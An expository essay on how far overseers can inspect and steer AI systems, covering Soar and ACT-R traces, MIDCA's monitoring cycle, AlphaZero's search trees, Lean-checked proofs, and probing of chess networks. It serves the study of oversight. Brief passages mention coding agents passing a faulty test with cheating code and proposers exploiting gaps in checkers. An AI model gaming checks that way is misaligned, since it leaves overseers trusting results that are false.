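Sometimes Soar lacks the knowledge to continue. There may be no proposed operator, several that the preferences cannot separate, or a selected operator that no rule can carry out. Soar treats each case as an impasse and opens a substate, a separate workspace linked to the original state. If the six moves are tied, Soar can use rules in the substate to try each one on an internal model and find which comes closest to the tower. The rules then return a preference to the original state as the substate's result. This preference breaks the tie, and Soar deletes everything else in the substate.

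The Soar manual lists commands for reading and changing nearly all of this:

| Step | What an engineer can read | What an engineer can change |
|---|---|---|
| Input and inference | The triples, and which rules match them fully or partly | Add or remove a triple |
| Proposal and comparison | The proposed operators and their preferences | Add or delete a rule |
| Selection | The chosen operator, or a prediction of the next one | Force a different choice |
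| Impasse and substate | The type of impasse and the local triples | Limit how deep substates may go |
| Application and output | The rules that fire and the motor command | Halt the run when a named rule fires |

Changing a triple by hand is risky because it bypasses the mechanism that retracts outdated inferences. A triple that an engineer adds may stay in memory after the situation that justified it has passed.

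Soar's top state is also a good place to check irreversible actions before the system takes them. Only the top state has perception and motor buffers, so every exchange with the outside world goes through it. According to Laird, this design is meant to let reasoning in the top state monitor all such exchanges. A rule that inspects motor commands there covers every action, however many substates there are.

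The agent's deliberation is harder to recover afterwards because Soar's episodic memory, its automatic record of past experience, stores the top state and leaves out substates. An overseer who wants to know which moves the agent considered needs an outside log. Soar's *trace* command can print one rule by rule, but only if somebody switched it on beforehand.

### ACT-R's buffers and numbers

ACT-R keeps far less in view at once. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*, by Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, describes a design in which separate modules for perception, movement, goals and memory place records in buffers, and a system of rules responds to the patterns there. Each record, called a chunk, has named slots with values. Each buffer normally holds one chunk, so the whole state that the rules can test fits into a few short records.

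Suppose the refund assistant ran on ACT-R and received a claim for something bought 40 days ago. The goal buffer holds the claim. One rule matches it and requests the shop's return window from memory. Memory places a chunk with the value 90 days in the retrieval buffer, and a second rule compares the two numbers and approves the claim. An engineer who pauses the run between the two rules can read both buffers, and changing 90 to 30 would make the second rule refuse the claim.

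Two kinds of number also influence the outcome. When several rules match, ACT-R fires only one, and the choice depends partly on each rule's utility, a score that goes up or down with reward. Retrieval from memory depends on activation. Brasoveanu (2015), in *Intro to the ACT-R subsymbolic level for declarative memory*, gives the activation of a chunk *i* as:

A_i = B_i + Σ_j W_j S_ji, where B_i = ln(Σ_k t_k^−d)

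B_i reflects past use. t_k is the time since the *k*-th use, and the decay rate d is usually 0.5, so a use *t* seconds ago contributes 1/√t. The other term reflects context, where W_j is the attention on element *j* of the current goal and S_ji is how strongly that element is associated with the chunk. ACT-R also adds random noise and retrieves the matching chunk with the highest total.

Now suppose the shop has extended its return window from 30 days to 90 and nobody has removed the old figure from memory. The agent used the old figure 4, 25 and 100 seconds ago, and the new one once, a second ago. Leaving context and noise aside, the old figure has an activation of ln(0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1), or −0.22, and the new one has ln(1), or 0. The new figure's activation is higher, so the agent retrieves it and approves the claim. If the same claim had arrived a minute later, with the same rules and stored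 facts, the activations would have been −1.16 for the old figure and −2.06 for the new one, and the agent would have refused the claim.

An engineer can compute both activations exactly and still learn little from them. Different histories can produce the same number. One use 4 seconds ago gives −0.69, and so do five uses about 100 seconds ago. The engineer also can't tell from the number why the more active chunk is the right one for this customer. The rule that compares the age of the purchase with the window states what the decision depends on, so a shop manager could read it and object to it.

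Even the meaning of a chunk's activation value is open to dispute. ACT-R's developers describe it as the log odds that the chunk will be needed. *Understanding ACT-R* (2013) objects that the literature uses such terms without proving that the quantity equals what it should, and that sources treat decay differently without explaining why.

The agent's own rules cannot read activation or utility. Laird describes a "wall" in both architectures between an agent's data and these statistics about the data, so a programmer cannot write a rule that triggers a request for help whenever a retrieval was narrowly decided. Laird suggests that future versions might let rules read activation as a sign of confidence, but is more wary of letting rules change it.

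### How chunking shortens the trace

Soar can learn from an impasse so that it does not recur. The mechanism's name is chunking, although what it produces is a rule and has nothing to do with ACT-R's chunks. Soar's *explain* page in the manual works through a small example, in which an agent has decided to pick up a block but has no rule for the next movement of its gripper. In the substate, five rules fire:

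1. The first links the substate to the top state.
2. The second copies in the name of the current operator, pick-up.
3. The third notes which block the agent wants.
4. The fourth proposes moving the gripper above that block, because the block is clear and the gripper is raised, empty and above something else.
5. The fifth writes the motor command.

Soar then traces backwards from the command. If a rule tested a triple that existed only in the substate, Soar continues to the rule that created that triple. If the triple came from a higher state, it becomes a condition of the new rule. Soar ends up with one rule that has 14 conditions and 2 actions. Roughly, if an agent is picking up a clear block and its gripper is raised, empty and somewhere else, the rule moves the gripper above the block. The next time this situation arises, the rule fires immediately and Soar doesn't open a substate.

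According to the Soar manual's chapter *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, some agents compress hundreds of rule firings into one this way. Later runs leave a much shorter trace, which shows that the new rule fired but none of the steps that once led to the same action. The rule remains readable, unlike a search that training has absorbed into a network's weights. Its conditions may explain the action better than the original deliberation did, since they leave out the dead ends. But an overseer who wants to know what alternatives the agent weighed, or why the rule exists, needs a record from when the rule was learned. Soar can keep one for every rule with little overhead, but the setting is off by default.

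The learned rule can also be wrong in ways that the original deliberation was not. Suppose a refund agent may pay without evidence only as a last resort, and a preference in the substate marks that option as the worst. The agent tries everything else first and then pays. By default, the new rule does not include the reasoning behind such preferences, so it may pay the next customer without trying anything else. Facts from long-term memory cause a similar problem. If the agent looked up the 90-day window during the substate, the learned rule may keep applying it after the shop changes the stored figure. An overseer could therefore correct the figure and see the new value in memory while the agent still acts on the old one.

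Improvements to chunking have made the rules Soar learns more general, so an arithmetic agent that learned 1,263 rules in version 9.4 learns only 8 in version 9.6. Eight rules are much easier to read, but a mistake in one affects many more cases. Chunking is off by default, and engineers who turn it on can restrict it to certain states, halt the run after each new rule, or delete a rule they distrust. ACT-R adopts new rules more gradually. It merges pairs of rules that fire in sequence, but the merged rule starts with a low utility and has to be learned repeatedly before it displaces the originals. This gives a reviewer some time to find a bad rule before it controls behaviour.

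### A shared board and a second cycle

Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program from the 1970s, took the idea of shared memory further. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) describes how it worked. All partial results went onto one store, the blackboard, in layers that ran from sounds up to words and phrases. Each component, called a knowledge source, responded to certain changes on the blackboard. One might combine syllables into a possible word, and another might use that word to predict the next. A scheduler chose the next component to run from those with something to contribute, so the order of work depended on the state of the solution.

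A blackboard gives an overseer all the intermediate results in one place, and correcting a hypothesis there corrects it for every component. An error can spread just as widely, as cheats did through the shared record of Vaid's coding agents. The board also shows only the current hypotheses, so to explain how a wrong word got there, an engineer also needs the scheduler's log of which contributions were waiting at each moment and which one ran.

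MIDCA, a more recent architecture, has a second control cycle that monitors the first. The first cycle perceives, plans and acts, and leaves a trace. The second reads the trace, looks for anomalies and diagnoses their cause. It can then change how the first cycle works, for instance by replacing its planner or its way of handling goals. If a refund agent kept asking a customer for a photograph that was already on file, the second cycle could detect the repetition and switch the first to a different planner during the same conversation.

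MIDCA's second cycle both monitors the first and has the authority to act on what it finds. Soar, by contrast, uses the same operators and substates for ordinary deliberation and for reasoning about its own difficulties. MIDCA's separation of the two cycles makes outside oversight easier, because a person or an independent program could read the same trace and use the same controls as the second cycle. However, the second cycle still depends on what the trace contains, and its diagnoses need checking.

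### What language agents have taken over

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) applies this tradition to agents built on language models. Its framework, CoALA, gives an agent a working memory for its current goals, observations and intermediate results. Long-term memory has the same three parts as Soar's: procedural memory for how to act, semantic memory for facts, and episodic memory for past events. The agent uses internal actions to read from, write to or reason over these memories, and external actions to affect the world, for example through a tool or a robot arm. In each decision cycle, the agent proposes and evaluates possible actions, selects one, carries it out and observes the result.

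On paper, this is very close to Soar. The main difference is procedural memory, which consists of rules in Soar but of ordinary code and model weights in a language agent. Sumers and colleagues compare a language model to a production system, a set of rules for rewriting text or symbols. A classical rule might replace the string XYZ with XWZ, while a language model takes a text X and adds a continuation Y drawn from a probability distribution. They consider opaqueness the language model's main disadvantage, because people can read the classical rules but not the model's billions of parameters.

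Fan and Lan compared ten cognitive architectures with eight general agent frameworks and 42 specialised systems, up to 26 July 2026, to see how much of the older control machinery modern agents have adopted. They graded how deeply each mechanism had been implemented. At D2, a system has the data structures for the mechanism. At D3, a defined trigger runs it automatically, and at D4, experience changes how it runs in future. The grades below are for the deepest examples they found.

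| Architecture | Grade | What modern systems have | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT-R | D4 | Policies for storing and retrieving memories that improve with experience | A single law linking activation, retrieval time and choice of action |
| Soar | D4 | Failure diagnosis, reversible branches and learning from failure, in separate systems | One system joining a typed impasse, a protected substate, a typed result and a learned rule |
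| Hearsay-II | D2 | Shared messages and state | A common partial solution with a scheduler that works from it |
| MIDCA | D4 | Changes of method between trials | Authority to replace the planner or stopping rule during a run |

The gaps for Soar and MIDCA bear directly on oversight. Many agent frameworks save checkpoints, which preserve the agent's state so that an engineer can inspect or resume a run. An impasse also shows when the agent lacks knowledge and what kind it lacks, which makes it a natural moment to involve a person. Likewise, Fan and Lan count a guardrail as equivalent to MIDCA's second cycle only if it can diagnose a problem and change the method in use.

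These provisional grades come from a single coder and describe the best example of each mechanism, so a D4 does not mean that most agents have that mechanism. The missing combinations may also be less rare than the review suggests. During screening, Fan and Lan found that an existing system, GraSP, already filled a sixth gap they had proposed. *CogRec* (2025), which is not among their cases, comes close to filling the gap for Soar. It is a recommendation agent that runs on Soar and queries a language model when it reaches an impasse. Chunking then turns the model's answer into a permanent rule.

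In *CogRec*, this advice arrives at moments an overseer can identify, and each answer becomes a rule that people can read and delete. But a bad answer also persists as a rule, and later traces will show an ordinary rule firing with no sign of where it came from. In Soar, a learned rule is correct if it gives the same result as the deliberation it replaces. A language model cannot guarantee that, because it might answer differently on a second call.

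### Text in place of symbols

A language agent's working memory is mostly plain text, so it may seem at least as easy to inspect as Soar's triples. A shop manager can read "the customer reports a cracked tank" without training, but most people would need training to read a page of Soar code. Soar's triples are also readable only if programmers choose sensible labels and use them consistently. Soar doesn't interpret attribute names, and according to its manual, a program would work just as well if its blocks were called chandeliers.

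In Soar, a symbol's effect comes entirely from the rules that test it, and an engineer can list those rules. When a rule does not fire, Soar can show which of its conditions matched and which did not. Engineers have no comparable way to trace the effect of a sentence in a language model's input. The model's answer may depend on the stated fact, the tone or the order of the paragraphs, and it might well change if the objects in a problem were renamed.

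Suppose an overseer deletes the record of damage from each version of the refund agent. Before the next selection, Soar retracts any proposal that depended on the record, and the overseer can predict this from the rules. In the language agent, the model may infer the damage from a later remark about water on the counter, or approve the refund for some other reason. To find out, the overseer has to run the model again, probably several times, because its outputs vary. Records of tool calls show what the agent then did, but the model may also have used reasoning it didn't write down.

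Text in working memory is therefore as readable as symbols, and often more so, but it is a much weaker basis for predicting or controlling what the agent will do. The difference is one of degree, because activation and utility also influence ACT-R and Soar from outside the rules, and the rules in a large set can interact in ways that nobody foresaw. Rules also have a serious drawback. Sumers and colleagues attribute the decline of cognitive architectures in AI partly to their need for many hand-written rules and for domains that logical predicates can describe. Few shops could write a rule for every way a customer might describe a broken coffee machine. The refund pipeline avoids this problem by having a language model fill in the form and leaving the decision to rules.

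## What does a search loop guided by a neural network leave to inspect?

Game-playing programs such as AlphaGo and AlphaZero pass control between a search program and a neural network far more often than Soar passes it between rules and memory. The search program holds the rules of the game and builds a tree of possible continuations, while the network rates moves and positions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, extended the method to chess and shogi. DeepMind's earlier AlphaGo played only Go. AlphaZero searched about 80,000 chess positions a second and had a minute per move in matches, so it could search nearly five million positions before making a move. It stores a few numbers for each position, and an overseer who wants to know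 why it made a move has to start from those numbers.

### One simulation, step by step

Given a position, the network returns a probability for each move and a value between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). The probability is called the prior. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) likens it to an assessment "at a 'first glance' of the board", which influences the order in which the search tries the moves. The search itself, known as Monte Carlo tree search, consists of many short simulations with four steps each:

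1. Selection. The program starts from the current position and follows moves already in the tree until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated.
2. Expansion. It adds that position's legal moves to the tree.
3. Evaluation. The network supplies the position's value and the priors of its moves.
4. Backup. The program carries the value back along the path, adds one visit to every move on it, and updates each move's average value.

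When the simulations run out, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits. In training, it ran 800 simulations per move.

During selection, the program has to balance moves that have done well so far against moves it has hardly tried. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, give the rule. In position *s*, the program follows the move *a* with the highest score:

Q(s,a) + C · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

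Q is the average value of the simulations that went through the move, and P is the prior. N(s) counts visits to the position, and N(s,a) counts visits to the move. C sets how strongly the search explores, and it grows slowly as the search goes on. The second term favours moves with a high prior and few visits. It shrinks as a move's visits increase, so Q gradually outweighs the prior.

Suppose AlphaZero has run 100 simulations in a chess position, 80 on a quiet pawn move and 20 on a knight sacrifice, and C is 1. The last two rows of the table repeat the calculation with a lower prior for the sacrifice.

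| Move | Average value | Visits | Prior | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn move | 0.30 | 80 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| Knight sacrifice | 0.20 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Pawn move, changed prior | 0.30 | 80 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Knight sacrifice, changed prior | 0.20 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

With the original priors, the program tries the sacrifice next, although its average is worse. If the network then gives the new position a value of 0.62, backup raises the sacrifice's average from 0.20 to 0.22. With the changed priors, the program tries the pawn move instead. If the pawn move's average stayed at 0.30, it would get about 680 simulations in a row before the sacrifice got another, and by then a search of 800 simulations would be nearly over.

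A move that starts with a very low prior may get no visits at all. Its average starts at zero, so its score is the prior times the square root of N(s). If another move averages 0.30, a move with a prior of 1% would still be unvisited after 800 simulations, and a move with a prior of 0.1% would stay unvisited for roughly 90,000.

### Reading the tree

An overseer can read from the tree which moves the program searched, how many simulations each received, what result it estimated, and which replies it searched most. The visit counts also determine the move. If an engineer edits them so that the sacrifice has the most visits, the program plays it. The counts are therefore not a by-product of a decision made elsewhere, as the reasoning that a language model writes out may be.

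The network's value also keeps its meaning through training better than the refund form's "damage reported" field would under joint training, because training adjusts the value towards the actual result of each game and so keeps it an estimate of that result. The averages need careful reading because AlphaZero averages over everything it examined after a move, while conventional chess engines rate the move by the opponent's best reply. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging lets errors in the network's evaluations partly cancel out. But an average of 0.20 can describe a position that is slightly good against every reply, or one that is excellent against most replies and lost against one that the search has barely examined. An overseer has to look further down the tree to tell these apart.

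The search tree records the network's values but not the reasons for them. Older versions of Monte Carlo tree search estimate a position's value by playing quick, often random games from it to the end, and a program could store those games for an overseer to replay. AlphaZero's network gives only a number, such as 0.62, as its estimate of the position. The interface is typed, but a type check would accept any number between −1 and 1.

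Zahavy and colleagues tested AlphaZero on chess positions composed or collected because they confuse chess programs. With a million simulations per position, a quickly trained version solved 3.64% of one set of 53 puzzles and 11.76% of a smaller set. Another version, which could start practice games from the puzzle positions but was not shown the solutions, solved 96.23% and 76.47%. Both versions used the same rules and basic search method, so most of the first version's failures came from what its network had learned.

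In one of these puzzles, White can draw only by moving the king to a white square. The network gave every legal move about the same prior and predicted a win for White, while the search predicted a loss. Comparing the two estimates would warn an overseer that the program was evaluating the position incorrectly. But the overseer could not tell from the search tree why the network had predicted a win.

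Moves with low priors are a different problem, because the overseer can see them in the tree but finds no evidence about them. Silver and colleagues added random noise to the priors at the current position during training, so that the program would try moves to which the network gave low priors. *Exploring Explainable Multi-agent MCTS-minimax Hybrids in Board Game Using Process Mining* (Qian, Miller and Zhao, 2025) combines the selective search with a shallow one that examines every move, because a selective search can miss a crucial move and fall into a trap. An overseer who knows which move to check can run more simulations on it.

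### Turning the tree into an explanation

Few people could work through a search tree with millions of positions, so researchers have tried to generate explanations from it. Qian and colleagues consider three questions a user might ask: why the program recommends this move, why it does not recommend another, and what it would recommend later. They recorded decisions from 100 games of checkers and looked for patterns using process mining, a technique for reconstructing business procedures from event logs.

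Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, argue that a plain search tree contains little that people can readily understand. They add well-known search extensions that collect more statistics, and use the results to fill in sentence templates. One extension tracks the best and worst results still possible in each branch, so the program can show a player of the board game Breakthrough that a move "leads to a proven win in 2 turns", which is a fact about the game rather than an estimate.

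Their example from Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, shows how a correct figure can mislead. The program chose a move with an estimated 55% chance of winning, although 95 other moves had higher estimates, the highest at 100%. The explanation attributes the choice to a different statistic, on which the alternatives scored slightly worse, but omits how often the search had tried the move rated at 100%. The search ran 4,671 simulations over 221 moves, 1,111 of them on the chosen move, so the 100% estimate probably rests on very few simulations. A player who did not know this might conclude that the program had passed up a certain win.

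In *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026) replace the templates with a language model. An earlier system, LogiEx, translates each question into formal logic and evaluates it against the tree, but experts have to redesign the translation for every new problem. In the newer system, the search saves its tree at each decision, and users ask questions in ordinary English. The language model, Llama 3.3, identifies the type of question and the state, action or path it concerns. A separate component checks whether the tree contains enough evidence, and if it doesn't, the system runs more simulations from the relevant point. The language model then writes an answer from the visit counts, value estimates and risks.

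Lu and colleagues tested this on FrozenLake, a small grid world in which an agent must cross slippery ice without falling into holes. They wrote 21 questions, each paired with a saved tree.

| Task | Correct |
|---|---|
| Identify the type of question | 18 of 21 |
| Identify the state | 20 of 21 |
| Identify the action | 15 of 21 |
| Identify the path | 19 of 21 |
| Decide whether the tree can answer the question | 21 of 21 |
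| Mention all the key evidence in the answer | 15 of 21 |

Hand-written rules with a person in the loop earned the perfect score, so that score is not evidence about the language model. The last row comes from a keyword check, which tests whether an answer mentions the right facts but not whether it uses them correctly. In the one answer that Lu and colleagues print in full, the agent has moved left. The answer gives the risk of moving down as 34.1% in one paragraph and 78.4% in another. It then explains the move left by its "relatively lower risk", although the risk of moving left was 58.4%, and it never mentions the fourth possible move. Lu and colleagues ran no study with users and describe the evidence as preliminary.

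A program could catch the contradictory risk figures by comparing every number in an answer with the saved tree. Explaining a search has this advantage over explaining a network because the search leaves an exact record to check the explanation against. The extra simulations are also useful for moves that the original search neglected, but they show what the agent would have found if it had explored those moves, which did not influence the decision the user is asking about. When a network supplies the priors, the reason the search neglected those moves remains inside the network.

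### AlphaGeometry: a proposer and a deduction engine

AlphaZero uses the rules of chess to set the probability of every illegal move to zero, which guarantees that its moves are legal but not that they are good. In theorem proving, all that matters about a step is whether it follows from what came before, and the symbolic part can check that.

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents AlphaGeometry, in which a language model and a deduction engine take turns. Suppose the task is to prove that a triangle ABC in which AB equals AC has equal angles at B and C. The engine applies its geometric and algebraic rules until it can derive nothing new, and finds no proof. The language model then writes one sentence adding the midpoint D of BC. With D in the diagram, the engine can derive that BD equals DC, compare the triangles ABD and ACD, and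 complete the proof. On harder problems, the loop repeats, and the program explores many candidate constructions in parallel.

The engine itself derives every statement in the proof, so an unhelpful construction wastes time but cannot make an invalid argument pass. A person can also read each construction and deduction. On 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the engine alone solved 14, the engine with human-designed heuristics solved 18, and AlphaGeometry solved 25. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi et al., 2025) reports that its successor solved 84% of the IMO's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, compared with 54% for AlphaGeometry.

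The engine can also trace a conclusion back to the premises it needs, much as Soar traces a result back when it learns a rule. For a 2004 IMO problem, the trace showed that the proof never used one of the premises, so AlphaGeometry had proved a more general theorem. There is no similar trace from the midpoint D back to whatever in the language model's training prompted it.

This does not affect the validity of the proof. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) replaces the language model with hand-written heuristics for adding points, makes the deduction engine about 20 times faster, and outperforms AlphaGeometry without any neural network. An engineer who distrusts a proposer can therefore replace it and keep the same grounds for trusting the proofs. Few pipelines allow such a clean replacement, because later components usually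 depend on the mix of outputs they receive.

### AlphaProof: a tree of checked steps

AlphaGeometry's engine works only for plane geometry. Lean is a programming language that can express most fields of mathematics. Its kernel, a small core program, checks complete proofs. A person or program builds a proof with short commands called tactics. Each tactic changes the proof state, which lists the known facts and the remaining goals.

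*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which searches over these states much as AlphaZero searches over chess positions. The network reads the current state as text, proposes several tactics, and estimates how many steps remain. Lean runs each tactic. AlphaProof discards the ones that fail, merges those that lead to the same state, and adds the rest to the tree. It then uses a version of AlphaZero's selection rule to choose where to continue. If a tactic splits a goal into several parts, AlphaProof must prove all of them, so the search favours the part that looks hardest.

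AlphaProof's search tree gives a less complete record of alternatives than AlphaZero's does in chess. A chess position has a limited number of legal moves, and AlphaZero's tree includes each one with its prior, even if the search rarely explores it. AlphaProof's tactics are free text, so they can't all be listed, and the tree has no record of a tactic that the network never proposes. The network proposes more tactics at states the search visits often, which widens the search in areas that already look promising.

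When AlphaProof works on one goal, it closes the others with a temporary axiom. If the axiom remained in the finished proof, it could prove anything. AlphaProof therefore runs every complete proof through Lean again from the beginning, and a separate command confirms that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. This final check does not depend on the network or on the search having worked properly.

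At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, taking two to three days for each. With a geometry problem solved by AlphaGeometry2, the combined score was 28 out of 42, enough for a silver medal. Some problems required finding an answer before proving it, so a Gemini language model guessed 500 answers to each. A model that proposes answers can be wrong most of the time and still be useful if a reliable checker tests them. A quick AlphaProof search disproved 99% of the wrong guesses for one problem and 98% for another, but only 7% for a third.

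Training gradually shifts work from the tree search to the network. AlphaZero and AlphaProof both train their networks on the results of their own searches, so a line that once took many simulations to find can later receive a high prior. Hubert and colleagues found that the fully trained AlphaProof solved about 30% of past IMO problems with 300 simulations, a rate earlier versions could not reach with vastly more simulations. The stronger system therefore leaves a smaller tree to inspect for the same problem, and its training, unlike Soar's chunking, adds no readable rule to replace the missing search.

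### What a checked proof certifies

Progress since then has been fast. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), two systems each used Lean to solve all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates, and another, Gauss, produced about 200,000 lines of Lean to verify prize-winning proofs about sphere packing. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) applied an agent to 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The agent solved 9, at a few hundred dollars per problem, and also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences.

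Tsoukalas and colleagues also tried a much simpler agent, a guess-and-check loop between a language model and Lean. It solved the same Erdős problems, though at a higher cost on the hardest ones. A strong prover therefore does not need a search tree like AlphaProof's. An overseer who relied on such a tree could lose it with the next system, but the Lean check would still work.

Other systems write their proofs in ordinary language. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that an OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 IMO with such proofs, graded by former medallists. Huang (2026), in *Autonomous disproofs of the Erdős unit distance conjecture with GPT-5.5 Pro*, had an agent attempt the same disproof eight times and judged each attempt "correct or essentially correct". Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it, so a computer can discard invalid proofs before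 anyone reads them. This matters most when there are many proofs and most of them fail. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a Google DeepMind project in which only 6.5% of 200 graded solutions to Erdős problems were "meaningfully correct", so experts had to read about 15 solutions for each good one.

A checked proof may still be hard to understand. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) rewrites a Lean proof by an AI system called Aristotle in ordinary mathematical prose. The Lean proof certified the theorem, but people needed the prose version to follow the idea. Formal drafts can also help with understanding. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*, experts who worked with the agent of Tsoukalas and colleagues could concentrate on the unproved parts of a draft without going over the whole argument again.

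Lean also cannot check whether the formal statement matches the intended question. The published wording of Erdős problem 728 was vague when work on it began, so people had to settle on an interpretation before a proof could count as a solution. Hubert and colleagues found statements in a standard benchmark that were false or had contradictory premises. A prover can derive anything from contradictory premises, and Lean will accept the proof. Experts therefore translated the 2024 IMO problems into Lean by hand, and they failed to translate one of them successfully in the first day. AlphaProof's automatic translator correctly translated 60% of a sample of 50 IMO problems. An overseer can rely on the kernel to check 200,000 lines of proof, but somebody has to read the theorem and the definitions it uses.

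### Without an exact specification

Most decisions can't be checked as exactly as the theorem. In the refund loop, a program can verify that the order exists and that the amount is below 500 dollars, but not that the coffee machine's tank was cracked on arrival or that a refund is fair to this customer, because nobody has written down exactly what would make those statements true. There, the overseer has to rely on the language model's judgement, so the model's opacity matters again. Chess has the same problem for most of a game. The rules define legal moves and checkmate exactly, but until the search reaches the end of a line, the only evidence that a move is good is that the network and the search rate it highly.

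An approximate specification can do harm if the system searches hard enough for outputs that satisfy it. For example, the checker for Vaid's coding agents had one faulty test that only cheating code could pass. A proposer that makes thousands of attempts is likely to find such gaps sooner than one that makes a few, and the checker will approve the outputs that exploit them.

Proof search also has the advantage that a failed attempt wastes only computing time. Lean can restore any earlier proof state exactly, and AlphaZero can compute exactly which position follows each move. A refund assistant that searched ahead would have to predict how customers would respond, so its search tree would contain guesses about the world as well as about value. It also could not test a payment by making it and then undoing it.

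## What can be inspected when the search happens inside the network?

As training improves AlphaZero and AlphaProof, their networks need less search to find the same answers. Developers can also drop the search entirely, so that the network picks a move in a single pass. An overseer then has no tree of moves, visits and values to read. If the network looks ahead at all, it does so in its activations, where researchers need other methods to detect it.

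### How a loop becomes a single pass

Suppose a search of a chess position runs 800 simulations and gives 560 visits to a knight sacrifice, 160 to a pawn move and 80 to all other moves. A training example pairs the position with the shares 70%, 20% and 10%, and training adjusts the network until its move probabilities come close to them. After millions of examples, the network can approximate the result of a search in positions that nobody has searched. But the examples contain only the shares for the first move and omit the replies that the search examined, so training doesn't require the network to represent those replies in a readable form, or at all.

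*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), from Google DeepMind, applied this idea to chess. "Amortized" means that the developer runs the search once, during training, instead of at every move. *Stop Regressing* (2024) used the same set-up to train networks of up to 270 million parameters on 15 billion data points, taken from 10 million games that the chess engine Stockfish 16 had annotated. On a set of 10,000 puzzles, an improved training method raised the largest network's score to match that of an AlphaZero that ran 400 simulations per move. External search still helps at the highest level. *Chessformer* (2026) presents a network of 191 million parameters that plays without search, but its tournament results against fields that included Stockfish came from engines that combined such networks with search.

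Chess is one case of a broader pattern described in *AI System-to-Model Innovation* (Schiestle and Imbrie, 2025), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In this pattern, developers first obtain an ability by combining several components and later train one model to do the job without them. AlphaGo used one network to propose moves and another to evaluate positions. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, merged the two networks but kept the tree search. Many language-model applications use a separate retriever to fetch documents, whereas OneGen uses the language model's own internal vectors. Users once prompted language models to reason step by step, and OpenAI later trained its o1 model to do so by default.

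An overseer loses different things in each of these mergers. AlphaGo Zero still produces a search tree that an overseer can inspect, and o1 still writes out its reasoning, although OpenAI hides it from users. With OneGen, an overseer can read the fetched documents but can no longer replace the retriever on its own. Merging can save a lot of training time and hardware. AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo after 72 hours of training on 4 specialised chips, while AlphaGo had trained for months and used 48. Developers therefore have a reason to merge components even where separate ones would be easier to oversee.

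A language model can also search without an outside program and still write the search out. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) describes a model trained on search trees converted into text. The model writes its own small tree before it picks a move. An overseer can read this tree, but every value in it comes from the model, and no separate program enforces the rules of the game.

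### Probes and patches

When a network produces neither a search tree nor written reasoning, researchers mostly rely on probing and activation patching. A probe is a small model trained to read a chosen property from a network's activations. To test whether a chess network encodes the move it will make after the opponent's reply, researchers record its activations on thousands of positions, label each position with that move, and train a probe to predict the label from the activations. They then test the probe on new positions.

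A high probe score can mislead because the probe may have learned to work out the move itself. To check for this, researchers also train a probe on a copy of the network with random weights and compare the scores. A high score can also mislead if the network contains the information but doesn't use it.

Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information. It works like replacing a sentence in the refund agent's written reasoning, except that the replacement happens inside the network:

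1. Run the network on the original input and note the output.
2. Run it on a corrupted input that differs in one important detail, and store the activations.
3. Run it on the original input again, but replace one activation with its counterpart from the corrupted run.
4. Compare the new output with the first.

If the output changes a lot, it depended on information in the replaced activation. If it barely changes, the network may not use that activation, or it may hold the same information elsewhere. In a simpler variant called ablation, researchers set the activation to zero.

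### Look-ahead in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues applied these methods to Leela Chess Zero, an openly available engine modelled on AlphaZero. They removed the search and studied only the network that proposes moves, which Leela's developers had trained on search results from an earlier version. The network has 109 million parameters in 15 layers and reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. Each layer has a separate vector for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine or replace one square's activations at a time.

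In one of their puzzles, White can win only by moving a knight to g6. Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The researchers tested whether the network already represents the rook move, the third in this line, when it chooses the knight move. They did this by patching the activations on h4, and on the corresponding square in thousands of other puzzles.

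In layer 10, this reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. The researchers then excluded the squares they expected to matter and patched the most influential remaining square in each puzzle. This reduced the log odds by only 0.55, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.

They also found that one attention head, a component that moves information between squares, often carries it from the third move's square back to the first move's. The network has about 1.5 million attention values for each position. Setting just one of them to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could identify the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a randomly initialised network.

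These figures apply to selected positions. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and discarded those that a weaker network could solve or that Leela got wrong, which left about 22,500. They tested whether Leela looks ahead along a single line, but not whether it compares several lines, as a search does.

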